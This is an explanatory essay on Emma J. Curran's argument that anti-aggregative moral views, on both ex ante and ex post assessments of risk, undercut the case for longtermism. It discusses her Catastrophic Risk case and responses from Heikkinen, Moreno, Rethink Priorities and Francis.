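# Emma J. Curran's argument that scepticism about aggregation undercuts longtermism

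## What is the conflict between longtermism and scepticism about aggregation?

Longtermism is the view that in many decisions we should do what most improves the prospects of people in the very far future, thousands or even hundreds of thousands of years from now. The usual argument for it is that so many people may live in that future that a very small improvement in each person's chances adds up to an enormous total. The moral philosopher Emma J. Curran argues that this reasoning conflicts with a common doubt about aggregation, which means deciding what to do by adding up different people's claims. A claim is a person's moral reason for or against an option, based on how the option affects her own well-being. If we may not add up many weak claims to outweigh one strong claim, the number of future people supports longtermism much less than longtermists need it to.

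Curran completed her PhD at Cambridge in 2023, spent a year at Rutgers University and has been a lecturer in ethics at Oxford since 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Emma Curran* page. She makes her argument in three texts. The earliest is Curran's *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), a working paper issued in October by the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. The revised version, Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), appeared in the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. She dropped a case called Dose Distribution and added a section of objections, one of which had been a footnote in 2022. The third text, Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, is a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In it she applies the argument to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory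 that an act is right if it is permitted by principles that no individual could reasonably reject, and worries that the same reasoning might stop a government from protecting a city against a volcano. In all three texts she mostly writes "complaint" where others write "claim".

### The case for longtermism

The argument that Curran targets begins with a population estimate. If people settle other planets, humanity could last for up to 100 trillion years. Curran cites *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which estimates that the expected number of future people (the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability) is at least 100 trillion on a very conservative calculation and at least one quadrillion on a more reasonable one.

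The other premise is that nobody can steer the far future reliably, so a present-day project can at most raise any given future person's chance of some benefit by a tiny amount. But every one of those people gets that tiny increase. Suppose a project improves the survival chances of each of 100 trillion people by one in a billion. In expectation it saves 100,000 lives (10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10<sup>5</sup>), while a hospital that cures ten dying patients saves ten. Each patient gains about a billion times as much as any one of the future people, yet the project is ten thousand times better if the total is what matters. Curran's central example, Catastrophic Risk, makes the same kind of comparison on a smaller scale, between treating ten patients and slightly lowering the risk of an AI disaster for a hundred million people.

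If the argument for longtermism works, we might have to pass over people suffering around us in favour of people who do not yet exist. Curran points out that even when a project helps both, its justification would be its value in the far future, and the relief of present need would hardly matter.

Some philosophers reject the argument at this first stage. They distrust any decision theory on which tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine what we should do, or they think, as David Thorstad does, that reducing existential risk has far lower expected value than longtermists suppose. Curran grants longtermists' estimates of expected value but disagrees about what follows from them.

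### From best to obligatory

Curran distinguishes two theses. Axiological longtermism is the view that, in many decisions, the option that most improves the prospects of far-future people also brings about the most expected good. Deontic longtermism is the view that, in many decisions, we are morally obliged to choose that option. Someone can accept the first thesis and deny the second, because the best option is not always the one we are obliged to choose.

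Greaves and MacAskill appeal to the stakes to move from the claim that the long-term option is best to the claim that we ought to choose it. Heikkinen (2022) reconstructs their reasoning in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. Because the future is so vast, the long-term option, if it is best at all, is best by a huge margin, and anyone who chooses otherwise gives up an astronomical amount of expected value. Moral restrictions and prerogatives can normally justify doing less than the best, but they lose their force when the stakes are high enough. For instance, we should not normally lie, but we should lie to a murderer if ten people will otherwise die. So in decisions about the far future, where the stakes are highest, we ought simply to do what is best.

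The Effective Altruism Forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes a more guarded version of the principle from Greaves and MacAskill. It applies only when the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint (such as the rule against killing) applies, and the agent's prerogative to favour her own life is comparatively minor. In those cases, she ought to choose an option close to the best. The post defends this as "an extremely modest principle", since even moderate deontologists think that some constraints can be overridden. Curran attributes the same argument to the version of the paper that Greaves and MacAskill prepared for *Essays on Longtermism*. She reads it as an argument from opportunity cost, on which the good we forgo by not investing in the far future is so large that we have a duty to invest.

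Heikkinen replies that it matters how the stakes are made up. In the examples that make the principle attractive, the individual claims already favour breaking the rule, or at least do not oppose it. A person's claim to escape death is much stronger than anybody's claim not to be lied to, and if we kill one person to save thousands, each of the thousands has a claim as strong as the victim's. But suppose that by leaving one person to die we could ensure that nobody in the history of the universe ever has a broken nail. The total harm prevented may be overwhelming, but nobody with a broken nail has a claim anywhere near as strong as the dying person's, and people who reject aggregation deny that the total settles the matter. Heikkinen was responding to a 2019 version of the longtermist paper and says that nothing important depends on which version is used.

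The reply seems to apply to the guarded wording too. Someone who saves one person from death rather than many people from broken nails denies that high stakes in total are high stakes in the sense that could bind her. She is not citing a side-constraint or favouring her own interests. Another defence, from the Forum post, is that good people care about acting well and not merely about doing their duty, so reasons to do the most good can be decisive even if we never speak of obligation. That helps only if the long-term option is at least permissible. Heikkinen and Curran think that opponents of aggregation may have to call it impermissible, because choosing it leaves a stronger claim unmet.

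Greaves and MacAskill anticipated this problem. In a passage that Heikkinen quotes from the 2019 version, they mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter, a protester and someone cutting her carbon emissions. Each does almost nothing for any particular other person, yet in at least some such cases the act is clearly obligatory. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can matter unless a much larger claim competes with them. We have reason to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. This reply handles the voter's case but is less convincing for the soldier, who has a large claim of his own against going. To explain his duty to fight, an opponent of aggregation probably needs some other source of duty, such as citizenship. Heikkinen mentions this option without committing himself to it.

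### Why anyone resists adding up

Opposition to aggregation rests first on cases such as Curran's Late Train. A bystander sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. She can pull a lever to brake the train remotely, which would save the man but make all the passengers late. If she does not, the train will kill him. Curran's 2022 version makes the passengers "very late", while her 2025 version makes them only "somewhat late", which sharpens the contrast between their loss and the man's. She also stipulates that the delay has no wider consequences, such as a patient missing urgent treatment.

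Most people think the bystander must pull the lever, however many passengers the train carries. But if small harms add up, then with enough passengers the total inconvenience is worse than one death. One response is to deny that any amount of lateness could be worse than a death, which is a claim about value. Curran sets this response aside, partly because she finds such views implausible, though she expects much of her argument to apply to them too. The other response is to accept that the outcome in which the man dies might be better, but insist that the bystander must save him anyway. This is the scepticism about aggregation that Curran works with. It is deontic, meaning that it limits what we may do with people's claims without changing how outcomes are ranked.

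Two deeper reasons support the verdict. The first is the separateness of persons, an idea that Curran traces to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. No passenger suffers more than one delay. If we combine the delays into one giant claim and weigh it against the man's claim to his life, we imagine a single being who suffers them all, and no such being exists. The second reason, from Frances Kamm, is respect. Someone who weighs a crowd's inconvenience against a man's life fails to take seriously what he stands to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether respect forbids us to consider the smaller claims at all, or only forbids us to count them as part of our reason for abandoning him.

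Taken alone, the separateness of persons counts against more kinds of aggregation than most sceptics want to reject. Nobody suffers the sum of ten cases of quadriplegia either, but many of them would save ten people from quadriplegia before saving one from death. The thought about respect fits their judgements better, since weighing a dying person's life against ten such injuries hardly insults her.

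This difference divides the sceptics. Curran calls a moral view anti-aggregative if it does not always decide by summing claims. On a fully non-aggregative view, we never add claims. We compare them in pairs and choose the option whose strongest unmet claim is weakest. Curran notes that non-aggregationists have found other grounds for saving the greater number, so they need not toss a coin between saving one person and saving five from the same fate. Scanlon's contractualism is fully non-aggregative. As Curran presents it, people may reject a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and we must consider their objections one at a time.

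On a partially aggregative view, we may add up only relevant claims. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the claim it competes against. We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Alex Voorhoeve first proposed a view of this general type.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim against death has strength 100, a claim against quadriplegia 60 and a claim against arriving late 0.01. A full aggregationist lets the man on the track die if the train carries more than 10,000 passengers. A partial aggregationist stops the train however many passengers it carries, because 0.01 is not relevant to 100, but she saves ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, by 600 to 100. A full non-aggregationist also stops the train, but saves the one person from death and lets the ten become quadriplegic. Few people are comfortable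 with letting the ten become quadriplegic, which explains much of the appeal of partial aggregation. However, its defenders must say how weak a claim can be, compared with another, before it is no longer relevant. The difficult question for longtermism is whether a minute change in someone's chance of dying is relevant to another person's near-certain death.

### Chances and outcomes

Unlike Late Train, which involves no uncertainty, projects for the far future have highly uncertain effects. Opponents of aggregation therefore have to decide how to assess a person's claim when nobody knows who will be harmed. They can assess claims ex ante, by how an option changes each particular person's prospects, or ex post, by considering the claims of whoever would turn out to be harmed or helped.

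To show how much these differ, Curran used Dose Distribution, a case she adapted from Norman Daniels. We have five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five doses, which would almost certainly cure him. Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and we cannot tell which. Giving each of them one dose would vaccinate all five and prevent that case.

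Ex ante, we compare each named person's expected well-being with and without the doses. Bernard has a claim against near-certain death, and each of the other five has a claim against a one-in-five risk of death. In pairwise comparison, Bernard's claim is much stronger than any of theirs. Ex post, we identify people by what happens to them, as in "the person who would die without the vaccine". We do not know who fits that description, but we know that someone does. That person's claim against death is as strong as Bernard's, so the options are tied.

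The choice of perspective matters here only if we refuse to add people's claims together. For a full aggregationist, five claims against a one-in-five risk of death add up to the equivalent of one death, so the options are equally good from either perspective.

Ex post claims weaken in two variants of the case. In the first, there is only a 60 per cent chance that one of the five will fall ill, so Curran discounts the claim of the person who would die by 40 per cent. The less an option changes the probability of a harm, the larger the discount. If a vaccine removes a 60 per cent chance of a death, the claim in its favour keeps 60 per cent of its strength. Economists often use "discounting" for giving less weight to later harms, but Curran's discount does not depend on when the harm occurs.

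Suppose instead that each of the five runs an independent one-in-five risk, so that anything from none to all of them could die. There are now five ex post claims, and Curran discounts the first according to the probability of at least one death, the second according to the probability of at least two, and so on. On the binomial distribution, the first claim keeps about 67 per cent of its strength, the second 26 per cent, the third 6 per cent, the fourth 0.7 per cent and the fifth 0.03 per cent. These percentages again add up to one expected death, but only the first claim could plausibly be strong enough to compete with Bernard's by itself.

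The case for the ex post view is that a life matters equally whether or not we can identify the person in advance. Heikkinen prefers the ex ante view, for a reason he takes from Johann Frick. It concerns a choice between two programmes to vaccinate a million children who will otherwise all die. In the first, the vaccine fails in 10,000 children whom nobody can identify beforehand. In the second, the vaccine protects every child from the disease but kills 10,000 whom we already know to carry a particular gene. Ex post, the programmes look the same. Ex ante, the children with the gene face certain death under the second programme, while nobody faces more than a one per cent risk under the first. Most people would say that we ought to choose the first. Curran's argument covers both views. Combining each with full or partial opposition to aggregation gives four positions, and she argues that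 all four conflict with longtermism, although some long-term projects can still be justified on the ex post positions.

### What Curran does not assume

Curran gives future people the same kind of claims as living people. If those claims turn out weak, she says, this is because we can do so little for each person. She does not take the easier route of resisting longtermism by saying that future people count for less.

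Curran also sets aside the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies change who will be born, so the people a policy affects would often never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off, or that they have any claim against it. Philosophers who think in terms of claims have often supposed that our duties to the far future depend on solving this problem. Curran argues that the solution hardly matters to anyone sceptical about aggregation, because even if future people have genuine claims, those claims would in most cases be extremely weak.

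Curran's 2025 article addresses only arguments from beneficence, our reasons to help others. It does not challenge prudential reasons for long-term projects or, presumably, a duty to preserve humanity's cultural achievements, which Heikkinen mentions as another possible basis for deontic longtermism. In the chapter, Curran also assumes that the number of future people stays fixed. This is a large simplification, because a project to prevent extinction mainly affects how many people there will ever be. Heikkinen does consider that case. He suggests that even if coming into existence benefits a person, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty, so an opponent of aggregation may still put the poor first.

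Unlike Curran, Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that distant future people have a lesser moral status at present than people now alive. He regards them as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He thinks they already have rights against us, so we wrong them by ignoring the climate even if a later generation repairs the damage in time. But he gives them a lesser status because he holds that expected personhood is valuable only for the sake of actual personhood. The living therefore come first when the interests at stake are equally weighty, though distant people can still prevail when the interests are very unequal. For example, preventing the worst of climate change for them takes priority over trivial benefits for us, but not over feeding people who are chronically hungry today, if we suppose the two needs are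 equally weighty. Floris concludes that strong longtermism, on which the far future is the most important consideration in what we do now, is false. He keeps a moderate version, on which improving the long-term future is one key moral priority among others.

Floris cites Curran once, in a note on recent work outside the consequentialist tradition, but does not answer her argument, which bears on his position. He gives future people lower standing and then counts their interests in full, without asking how much a climate policy changes any one person's chance of suffering. If the change is tiny for each person, and someone alive now has a serious claim to the same resources, an opponent of aggregation has the same reason to doubt moderate longtermism as strong longtermism.

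## Why are future people's claims weak when we look at each person's chances?

In Curran's central example, Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist called Arthur can afford to fund only one of two projects. The first is a procedure for ten patients who have exhausted every other treatment and who will certainly die without it but almost certainly live with it. The second is AI security research. In a country of 100 million people, each person has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during their lifetime, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk to five in ten million.

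If Arthur adds up expected lives, the research is the better choice. His donation to the research would reduce the expected number of deaths from the catastrophe from 100 (10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup>) to 50 (10<sup>8</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>). That saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the procedure.

On the ex ante view, Arthur has to compare the prospects of particular people. The procedure lowers a patient's chance of death from about 1 to about 0, while the research lowers a citizen's chance by 0.0000005. (Curran describes the citizen's claim as against a one-in-a-million risk, but by her own definition it depends on the difference Arthur makes, which is half of that.) A patient's claim is therefore about two million times as strong as a citizen's. On the illustrative scale, where a claim against death has a strength of 100 and a claim against arriving late has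 a strength of 0.01, a citizen's claim has a strength of 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the late passenger's.

The citizens in this example are already alive, but Curran uses it as a model of long-term projects because they too can usually change any one person's chances only slightly. At least some present-day projects, by contrast, make a large and nearly certain difference to the people they help. The example involves far fewer people than long-term projects might. But if the research protected 100 trillion people instead of 100 million, it would save 50 million lives in expectation without strengthening any individual's claim.

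If Arthur rejects all aggregation, he must compare one patient with one citizen at a time. The patient has the stronger claim in every comparison, so Arthur is obliged to fund the procedure, even if only one person is dying. In a parallel case from Curran's chapter, we can either give 100 million people a pill that removes a 0.005 per cent risk of a fatal disease or cure one man who already has it. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet the sick man's claim is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. Philosophers had already noticed that ex ante non-aggregative views have such implications, and Curran does not present the point as new. She adds that if a contractualist of this kind did fund a long-term project, the reason would be some strong claim that a corresponding short-term project satisfies.

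### Is a small risk relevant to a large one?

Partial aggregationists let Arthur add up the citizens' claims if those claims are relevant to the patients'. On the same scale, the citizens' claims would then outweigh the patients' by 5,000 to 1,000, so Curran has to show that they are not relevant.

Curran first argues that the separateness of persons and respect count against adding up small risks, as they do against adding up the delays in Late Train. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, and weighing them against a life seems disrespectful to someone facing near-certain death. The separateness of persons again rules out too much on its own, since many partial aggregationists would want to add up a thousand 49 per cent chances of death. So much of her case depends on her other argument, which uses Voorhoeve's account of relevance.

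Voorhoeve starts from the idea that each of us is permitted to care more about our own life and well-being than about other people's. We need not sacrifice our lives whenever that would bring about a better outcome. But this permission has limits, and it would be wrong to let someone die to avoid a sore throat. Voorhoeve applies the same limits to people who compete for help. A person who presses her claim may deprive someone else of help. If she has much less to lose than the other person, she exceeds her permission to favour herself, and her claim becomes irrelevant.

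Curran derives the Sacrifice Test from this. Suppose that A could save B from one harm by suffering another harm herself. A claim against A's harm is relevant to a competing claim against B's harm only if A may refuse to make the sacrifice. Curran needs only this necessary condition, which rules out any claim that fails the test. A claim that passes might still be irrelevant for some other reason.

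She then applies the test to risk with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably suffocate without help. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so although Harry sees no traffic, there is a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him if he crosses. Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross. If so, a claim against a tiny risk of death fails the test when it competes with a claim against a large one. The citizens' claims should fail even more clearly, because crossing such a road is probably more dangerous than a five-in-ten-million risk, and Arthur's patients are surer to die than the child is. On this argument, the partial aggregationist must fund the procedure too.

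Curran mentions in a note that people may judge more abstract cases differently. If you could stop a stranger from choking only by entering a lottery with a very small chance of death, some people might think you could refuse. Curran is not sure she shares this intuition, and would in any case give more weight to how people handle everyday risks, especially if we want a theory we can use. That is reasonable, but a child in danger and a lone passer-by may affect our judgement in ways unrelated to the size of the risk. A philanthropist's choice between two grants seems closer to the lottery.

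The test also applies to only one person's sacrifice at a time. Suppose that ten patients will live only if each of 100 million other people runs a separate five-in-ten-million risk of death. Any one of the 100 million should probably accept the risk. But if they all do, about 50 of them will die to save ten, and it is much less clear that they must all accept it. Someone who thinks they may refuse together will doubt that we can use the Sacrifice Test to decide when to add up claims.

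### Large risks and reliable projects

Arthur's research reduces an already tiny risk, whereas longtermists often worry about risks they consider much larger. Curran replies that the claims are weak mainly because we can reduce the risk so little, not because the initial risk is small. If the citizens faced a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and Arthur could lower it to 9.99995 per cent, each would have a claim to the same improvement as before. Curran attributes the small reductions to our limited ability to control the very far future.

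That explanation fits some projects better than others. To prevent an extinction that threatens us in the next few decades, we do not have to control events thousands of years away, even if most of the benefit would come then. The reduction in risk may still be tiny, but we need a separate reason to think so. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, a post by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, tries to give one by comparing work on extinction risk with the bednets that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) distributes. Fischer and his collaborator cite Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an asteroid that causes extinction and one in 30 for the largest human-made risk apart from AI. They assume a project might remove about one ten-thousandth of such a risk. Even for the one-in-30 risk, that improves a living person's chance of survival by only about one in 300,000.

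They concede that if the probability of extinction from AI is high enough and we can reduce it enough, AI safety work "clearly beats global poverty work", even for a contractualist. They add that the danger would have to threaten people now alive, and that estimates of it varied enormously when they wrote, with many of them quite low. So on the ex ante view, the case for AI safety work depends on how much a project can lower a particular person's risk. Someone who thinks a project can lower that risk by whole percentage points need not accept Curran's conclusion.

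Curran allows two exceptions. The first is for long-term projects that are reliable. If we leave money in trust, for instance, we may have a high probability of affecting the future, and her argument does not apply. The second is for future people who will be badly off. If they face a grave danger, we might have to give extra weight to even slight improvements in their prospects. Curran leaves this open. The extra weight would have to be very large to make up for a two-million-fold difference. Arthur's patients, who face certain death, presumably qualify for it as well.

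In her chapter, Curran says that an ex ante contractualist who wants to help the far future would have to look for "sure thing" interventions. Besides trusts, she suggests speeding up progress, perhaps by funding research or by spending on public health and literacy. If living conditions keep improving, faster progress will leave people at any given date better off than they would otherwise have been. (She leaves aside doubts about whether history shows any such trend.) But reliable projects may do little for each person. Bringing progress forward by five years might produce a huge total gain but make each life only slightly better. Each person's claim is then weak because the benefit is small, even though it is likely.

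Heikkinen gives an example which suggests that trusts face the same difficulty. Lisa must spend a million dollars from a will on medical treatment. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will operate for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people for minor ailments. Opponents of aggregation would say she should save the life. They might favour the foundation if it could treat serious illnesses instead. But Heikkinen finds it hard to imagine how we could guarantee major benefits in the far future, since bigger benefits are typically more uncertain.

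### Other routes to the same conclusion

Heikkinen's paper appeared three months before Curran's working paper and makes a similar comparison using real organisations. Sarah has a million dollars to give away. GiveDirectly, which transfers cash to extremely poor families, would use it to help about a thousand households. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use it for fundamental research on AI, which would have a very small probability of greatly improving the lives of an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen treats both escaping extreme poverty and living in a world with safe AI as major benefits, so the main difference is how likely people are to receive them. He concludes that, on the most plausible anti-aggregative views, Sarah should give to GiveDirectly.

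Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts with a reason to think that opponents of aggregation should be longtermists. These opponents look for the strongest individual claims. Since far more people will live in the future than live now, the person we could benefit most and the person with the worst life are probably both future people. This argument doesn't require adding up any claims.

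Moreno then brings in probabilities, which reverse this conclusion. Suppose we can either reduce A's probability of death by 0.00001 or save B from paraplegia with certainty. A has more to lose, but Moreno thinks we should help B, because we can do so little for A. The same applies to people in the far future, however much they have at stake. Moreno therefore favours the near to medium term, such as the next few centuries. More people will have lived in that period than are alive today, and we may still be able to help them with some confidence. Work on extinction risks could qualify if it has a good enough chance of success.

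Rethink Priorities reaches its verdict in three steps. The first is that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a grave one, which Fischer and his collaborator illustrate with a case of Scanlon's much like Late Train. The second step extends this to risk. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a one per cent chance, and we can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. Removing theirs would save two lives in expectation and removing Amy's only half a life, but Fischer and his collaborator conclude that Amy's claim probably prevails. They do not want to give priority to every slightly larger risk, and allow that we might save a thousand people from a 49 per cent risk before saving one from a 50 per cent risk.

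The last step applies this to bednets and extinction. Here they add a premise that Curran doesn't rely on, that any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even if we know who the parents will be, there are about 700 quadrillion possible combinations. If a person's claim shrinks with her chance of existing, the claims of future people almost vanish.

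Extreme suffering complicates the comparison, because some fates are much worse than death. Fischer and his collaborator think that a person plausibly has a stronger claim to have their risk of 50 years of torture cut from 0.0002 to 0.0001 than someone else has to have their risk of death cut from 0.2 to 0.1, although the second reduction is a thousand times larger. Preventing futures with such suffering might therefore take priority over helping the poor. They doubt that it does in practice, since an AI would have to be misaligned in a very specific way and powerful enough to inflict the suffering. They also find it hard to imagine justifying that priority to a child we could have protected from malaria.

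But bednets face a version of the same problem. Readers of Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a net gives each recipient only a small chance of escaping death. One reader used a figure of 0.3 per cent, which he thought too high for the average recipient. An ex ante contractualist should then apparently prefer a very expensive treatment for one dying person to nets that would save tens of thousands of people. Another reader suggested that we could treat any chance of death, however small, as relevant to any other, and Fischer welcomed the suggestion. This preserves the case for bednets, but it also lets Arthur add up the citizens' claims. We could avoid that by drawing a line somewhere between 0.3 per cent and five in ten million, but we would need a reason for putting it there. Fischer also suggests considering only the options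 a philanthropist already takes seriously, and asking which of those a contractualist would favour. Curran's own comparison avoids the problem, because her patients are certain to die without help.

### Identified and statistical lives

All this assumes that we should assess claims ex ante. Heikkinen, following Frick, argues for this on the grounds that it matters whether 10,000 known children face certain death or every child faces a one per cent risk. Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position on risk and credits Frick. Francis (2024) gives another case for the ex ante view in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. We can vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, but the vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. We should expect about 100 of them to die. Even so, if the disease is bad enough, vaccination is in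 every child's interest beforehand, and we can justify it to each of them. If we instead consider the claims of those who will die, it seems impermissible to vaccinate anyone. Francis finds the case persuasive but not decisive, because vaccination was not actually in the interest of the children who die.

The main objection to the ex ante view is that it can require us to save one identified person rather than any number of statistical lives, meaning people who will certainly die but whom nobody can identify in advance. In Francis's example, a lottery will randomly select 800 of eight million New Yorkers, and those 800 will die unless we save them. We can instead save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker runs only a one-in-10,000 risk, so on the ex ante view none of them has a claim that can compete with Ted's, and we must save him and let 800 people die. In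 Francis's more extreme version, the lottery will kill a trillion out of a quintillion people in Andromeda, and Ted will lose only his left hand. If a one-in-a-million risk of death is irrelevant to the certain loss of a hand, we must save the hand.

Some defenders of the ex ante view accept the verdict about Ted. According to Francis, Bastian Steuwer thinks it is defensible if the lottery is genuinely random and we are not merely ignorant of who will lose. Steuwer objects that describing the alternative as 800 deaths begs the question, since we could equally describe it as eight million small risks. Francis answers that both descriptions are true, and that 800 people will still die.

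Fischer told readers of the Rethink Priorities post that he considered the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He finds it compelling that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, even at some cost to the group, although he too is inclined to save the larger number in these examples. Since he thinks every moral theory has serious problems, he prefers to consult several and look for actions that most would support. He also points out that other things are often not equal in real choices. These points are a reason to give the ex ante view some weight, but they do not make the verdict about Ted more plausible.

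Frick replies that the ex ante comparison captures only part of morality, which he calls reasons of equity. These favour Ted, but we also have reasons to promote people's well-being, which can outweigh them and favour the New Yorkers. Francis thinks this leaves the hard problem unsolved. If we simply add up reasons of well-being, enough headaches will outweigh a death. If we find a way to count them that gives the right answer about both headaches and statistical lives, we already have a theory of partial aggregation under risk, and no longer need reasons of equity to supplement it.

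Frick's answer also weakens the case against longtermism. Heikkinen accepts that answer, and so has to stipulate that Sarah's donation to AI research would do more expected good than her donation to GiveDirectly, "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount". Longtermists think the difference is overwhelming. If well-being can outweigh equity when 800 lives are at stake, it might also do so when the expected gain is millions of lives.

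However, if we save Ted, 800 New Yorkers will certainly die, whereas if Arthur saves his patients, almost certainly nobody will die in the AI catastrophe. So someone can think it absurd to save Ted and still believe that Arthur should cure the ten patients.

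## Does it help to count the people who would actually die?

The ex post view gives the answer most people want about Ted and the New Yorkers, because each of the 800 people who will die has a full-strength claim. A longtermist who rejects aggregation might hope to defend projects for the far future in the same way. Such a project hardly changes any one future person's prospects, but if it saves somebody, that person has as much at stake as a patient dying today.

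Curran thinks this hope is mistaken, and notes that the ex post view is awkward to rely on anyway. It can reject an option that improves everyone's prospects, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. For example, it can reject the vaccine that would kill about 100 of 100 million children, even though the vaccine is in every child's interest beforehand.

The ex post view can also judge a series of acts differently from each act in the series, a problem for which Curran cites Caspar Hare. Suppose a nurse vaccinates the children one at a time. Each injection carries a tiny risk to one child, so we discount the claim against it almost to nothing and permit the injection. The same reasoning permits each of the other injections. Yet the ex post view seems to forbid the programme as a whole.

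### Separate risks and a shared risk

At first sight, the ex post view favours Arthur's AI research, which would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for 100 million people. If he funds the procedure instead, all ten patients will live and an average of 100 citizens will die. If he funds the research, the ten patients and an average of 50 citizens will die, for an average total of 60 deaths instead of 100.

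Curran accepts this reasoning if the risks are independent, as if each citizen held her own lottery ticket. The number of deaths would then very probably be between 80 and 120 without the research and between 36 and 64 with it. We can rank the claims as in Dose Distribution. The claim of the 75th person to die keeps more than 99 per cent of its strength, because the number of deaths will almost certainly be at least 75 without the research and below 75 with it. The first person to die has almost no claim, because at least one citizen will almost certainly die even with the research. Curran simplifies this to 50 claims against death.

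A partial aggregationist would therefore fund the research. A full non-aggregationist would find the strongest claims on each side nearly equal. She could also fund the research, provided she lets the larger number decide near-ties as well as exact ties.

But many of the risks that worry longtermists strike nearly everyone or no one. Curran's examples are global catastrophes, pandemics, global warming and s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale). Global warming is a doubtful example, because extra warming would presumably kill some people in almost every outcome. The AI catastrophe she describes fits better. Arthur's research lowers the chance that all 100 million citizens die from one in a million to five in ten million, and otherwise nobody dies.

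The figures of 100 and 50 deaths are averages of the only two possible outcomes, in which either no citizens die or 100 million do. Arthur cannot expect to save 50 people, and he can be 99.99995 per cent confident that his donation will save nobody from the catastrophe.

Ex post, there are now 100 million claims against death, one for each person who would die in the worst case. The research changes the probability of each death by 0.0000005, so each claim is discounted to that fraction of its full strength. If full strength is 100, the discounted strength is 0.00005, the same as for a citizen's ex ante claim. The two views agree because either everyone dies or no one does, so the chance that somebody dies is the same as the chance that any given person dies.

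In her working paper, Curran shows how aggregation would justify funding the research. If we add up the 100 million claims and then discount the total, we get the equivalent of 50 claims against death (10<sup>8</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>). A full aggregationist gets 50 whether she adds or discounts first. A full non-aggregationist can't add the claims, so she funds the procedure, as she does ex ante. A partial aggregationist can add the citizens' claims only if they are relevant.

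### What Arthur could tell the patients

Curran argues that the citizens' claims are not relevant by asking how Arthur could justify himself to the ten patients if he let them die. If the risks are independent, he could say that about 50 other people would have died if he had helped the patients instead. If the risk is shared, he cannot say this, because he is almost certain that nobody else would have died. Without such a justification, she thinks, counting the citizens' claims may well be disrespectful to the patients. Counting them also looks like adding up the delays in Late Train, since Arthur does not expect anyone to suffer the harm that the total represents.

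Arthur can also say that if he had saved the patients, there would have been a one-in-two-million chance that 100 million people he could have saved would die. This is a more serious reason than avoiding delays to a trainload of passengers, because no passenger could lose more than some time, while every citizen would lose her life in the catastrophe.

Francis considers a similar choice, in which we can save either 100 Texans from certain death or eight million New Yorkers from a one-in-10,000 chance of all being killed. Protecting the New Yorkers might be wrong, but Francis does not think it would be disrespectful to the Texans. I find it hard to believe that Arthur's reason becomes an insult merely because the probability is lower, though it may become weaker.

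Curran also argues from the Sacrifice Test. It would be wrong to let someone die just to avoid a five-in-ten-million increase in your own risk of death. A claim based on so small a risk therefore fails the test, though the test still covers only one person's sacrifice at a time.

If Curran is right, the ex post view supports a long-term project only when we can reasonably expect it to prevent a harm comparable to the one we would otherwise prevent now. She leaves it as an empirical question whether we can reasonably expect any project for the very far future to save even one life.

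### Do equal expected losses deserve equal treatment?

On Curran's account, Arthur should treat the two versions of his choice differently, although the research saves 50 lives in expectation in both. In the working paper, Curran presents this as a reason to reject "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", a principle Bastian Steuwer discusses. Roughly, the principle is that we should treat two options alike if they involve the same expected number of deaths. Curran replies that expected numbers have no moral importance in themselves. They are useful when they track what we can reasonably expect to happen, and so what we can say to justify our choice. When they do not, we have no reason to treat the options alike.

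It helps to compare several ways of saving 50 lives in expectation, in each of which one risk hangs over the whole group:

| People sharing the risk | Reduction in the risk | Expected lives saved | Strength of each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.00005% | 50 | 0.00005 |

With 100 people and a 50 per cent reduction, we save either 100 people or none, even though the average is 50. Few partial aggregationists would think this a reason to save ten patients instead, so a mismatch between the average and the possible outcomes cannot be enough to disqualify an option. Curran's argument must depend on how unlikely Arthur is to save anybody, which is a matter of degree. Somewhere between 50 per cent and 0.00005 per cent, a slightly lower probability would make the claims irrelevant, even if enough extra people shared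 the risk to keep the expected number of lives saved at 50. Partial aggregationists face a similar cut-off in cases without risk, so this one may not trouble them much.

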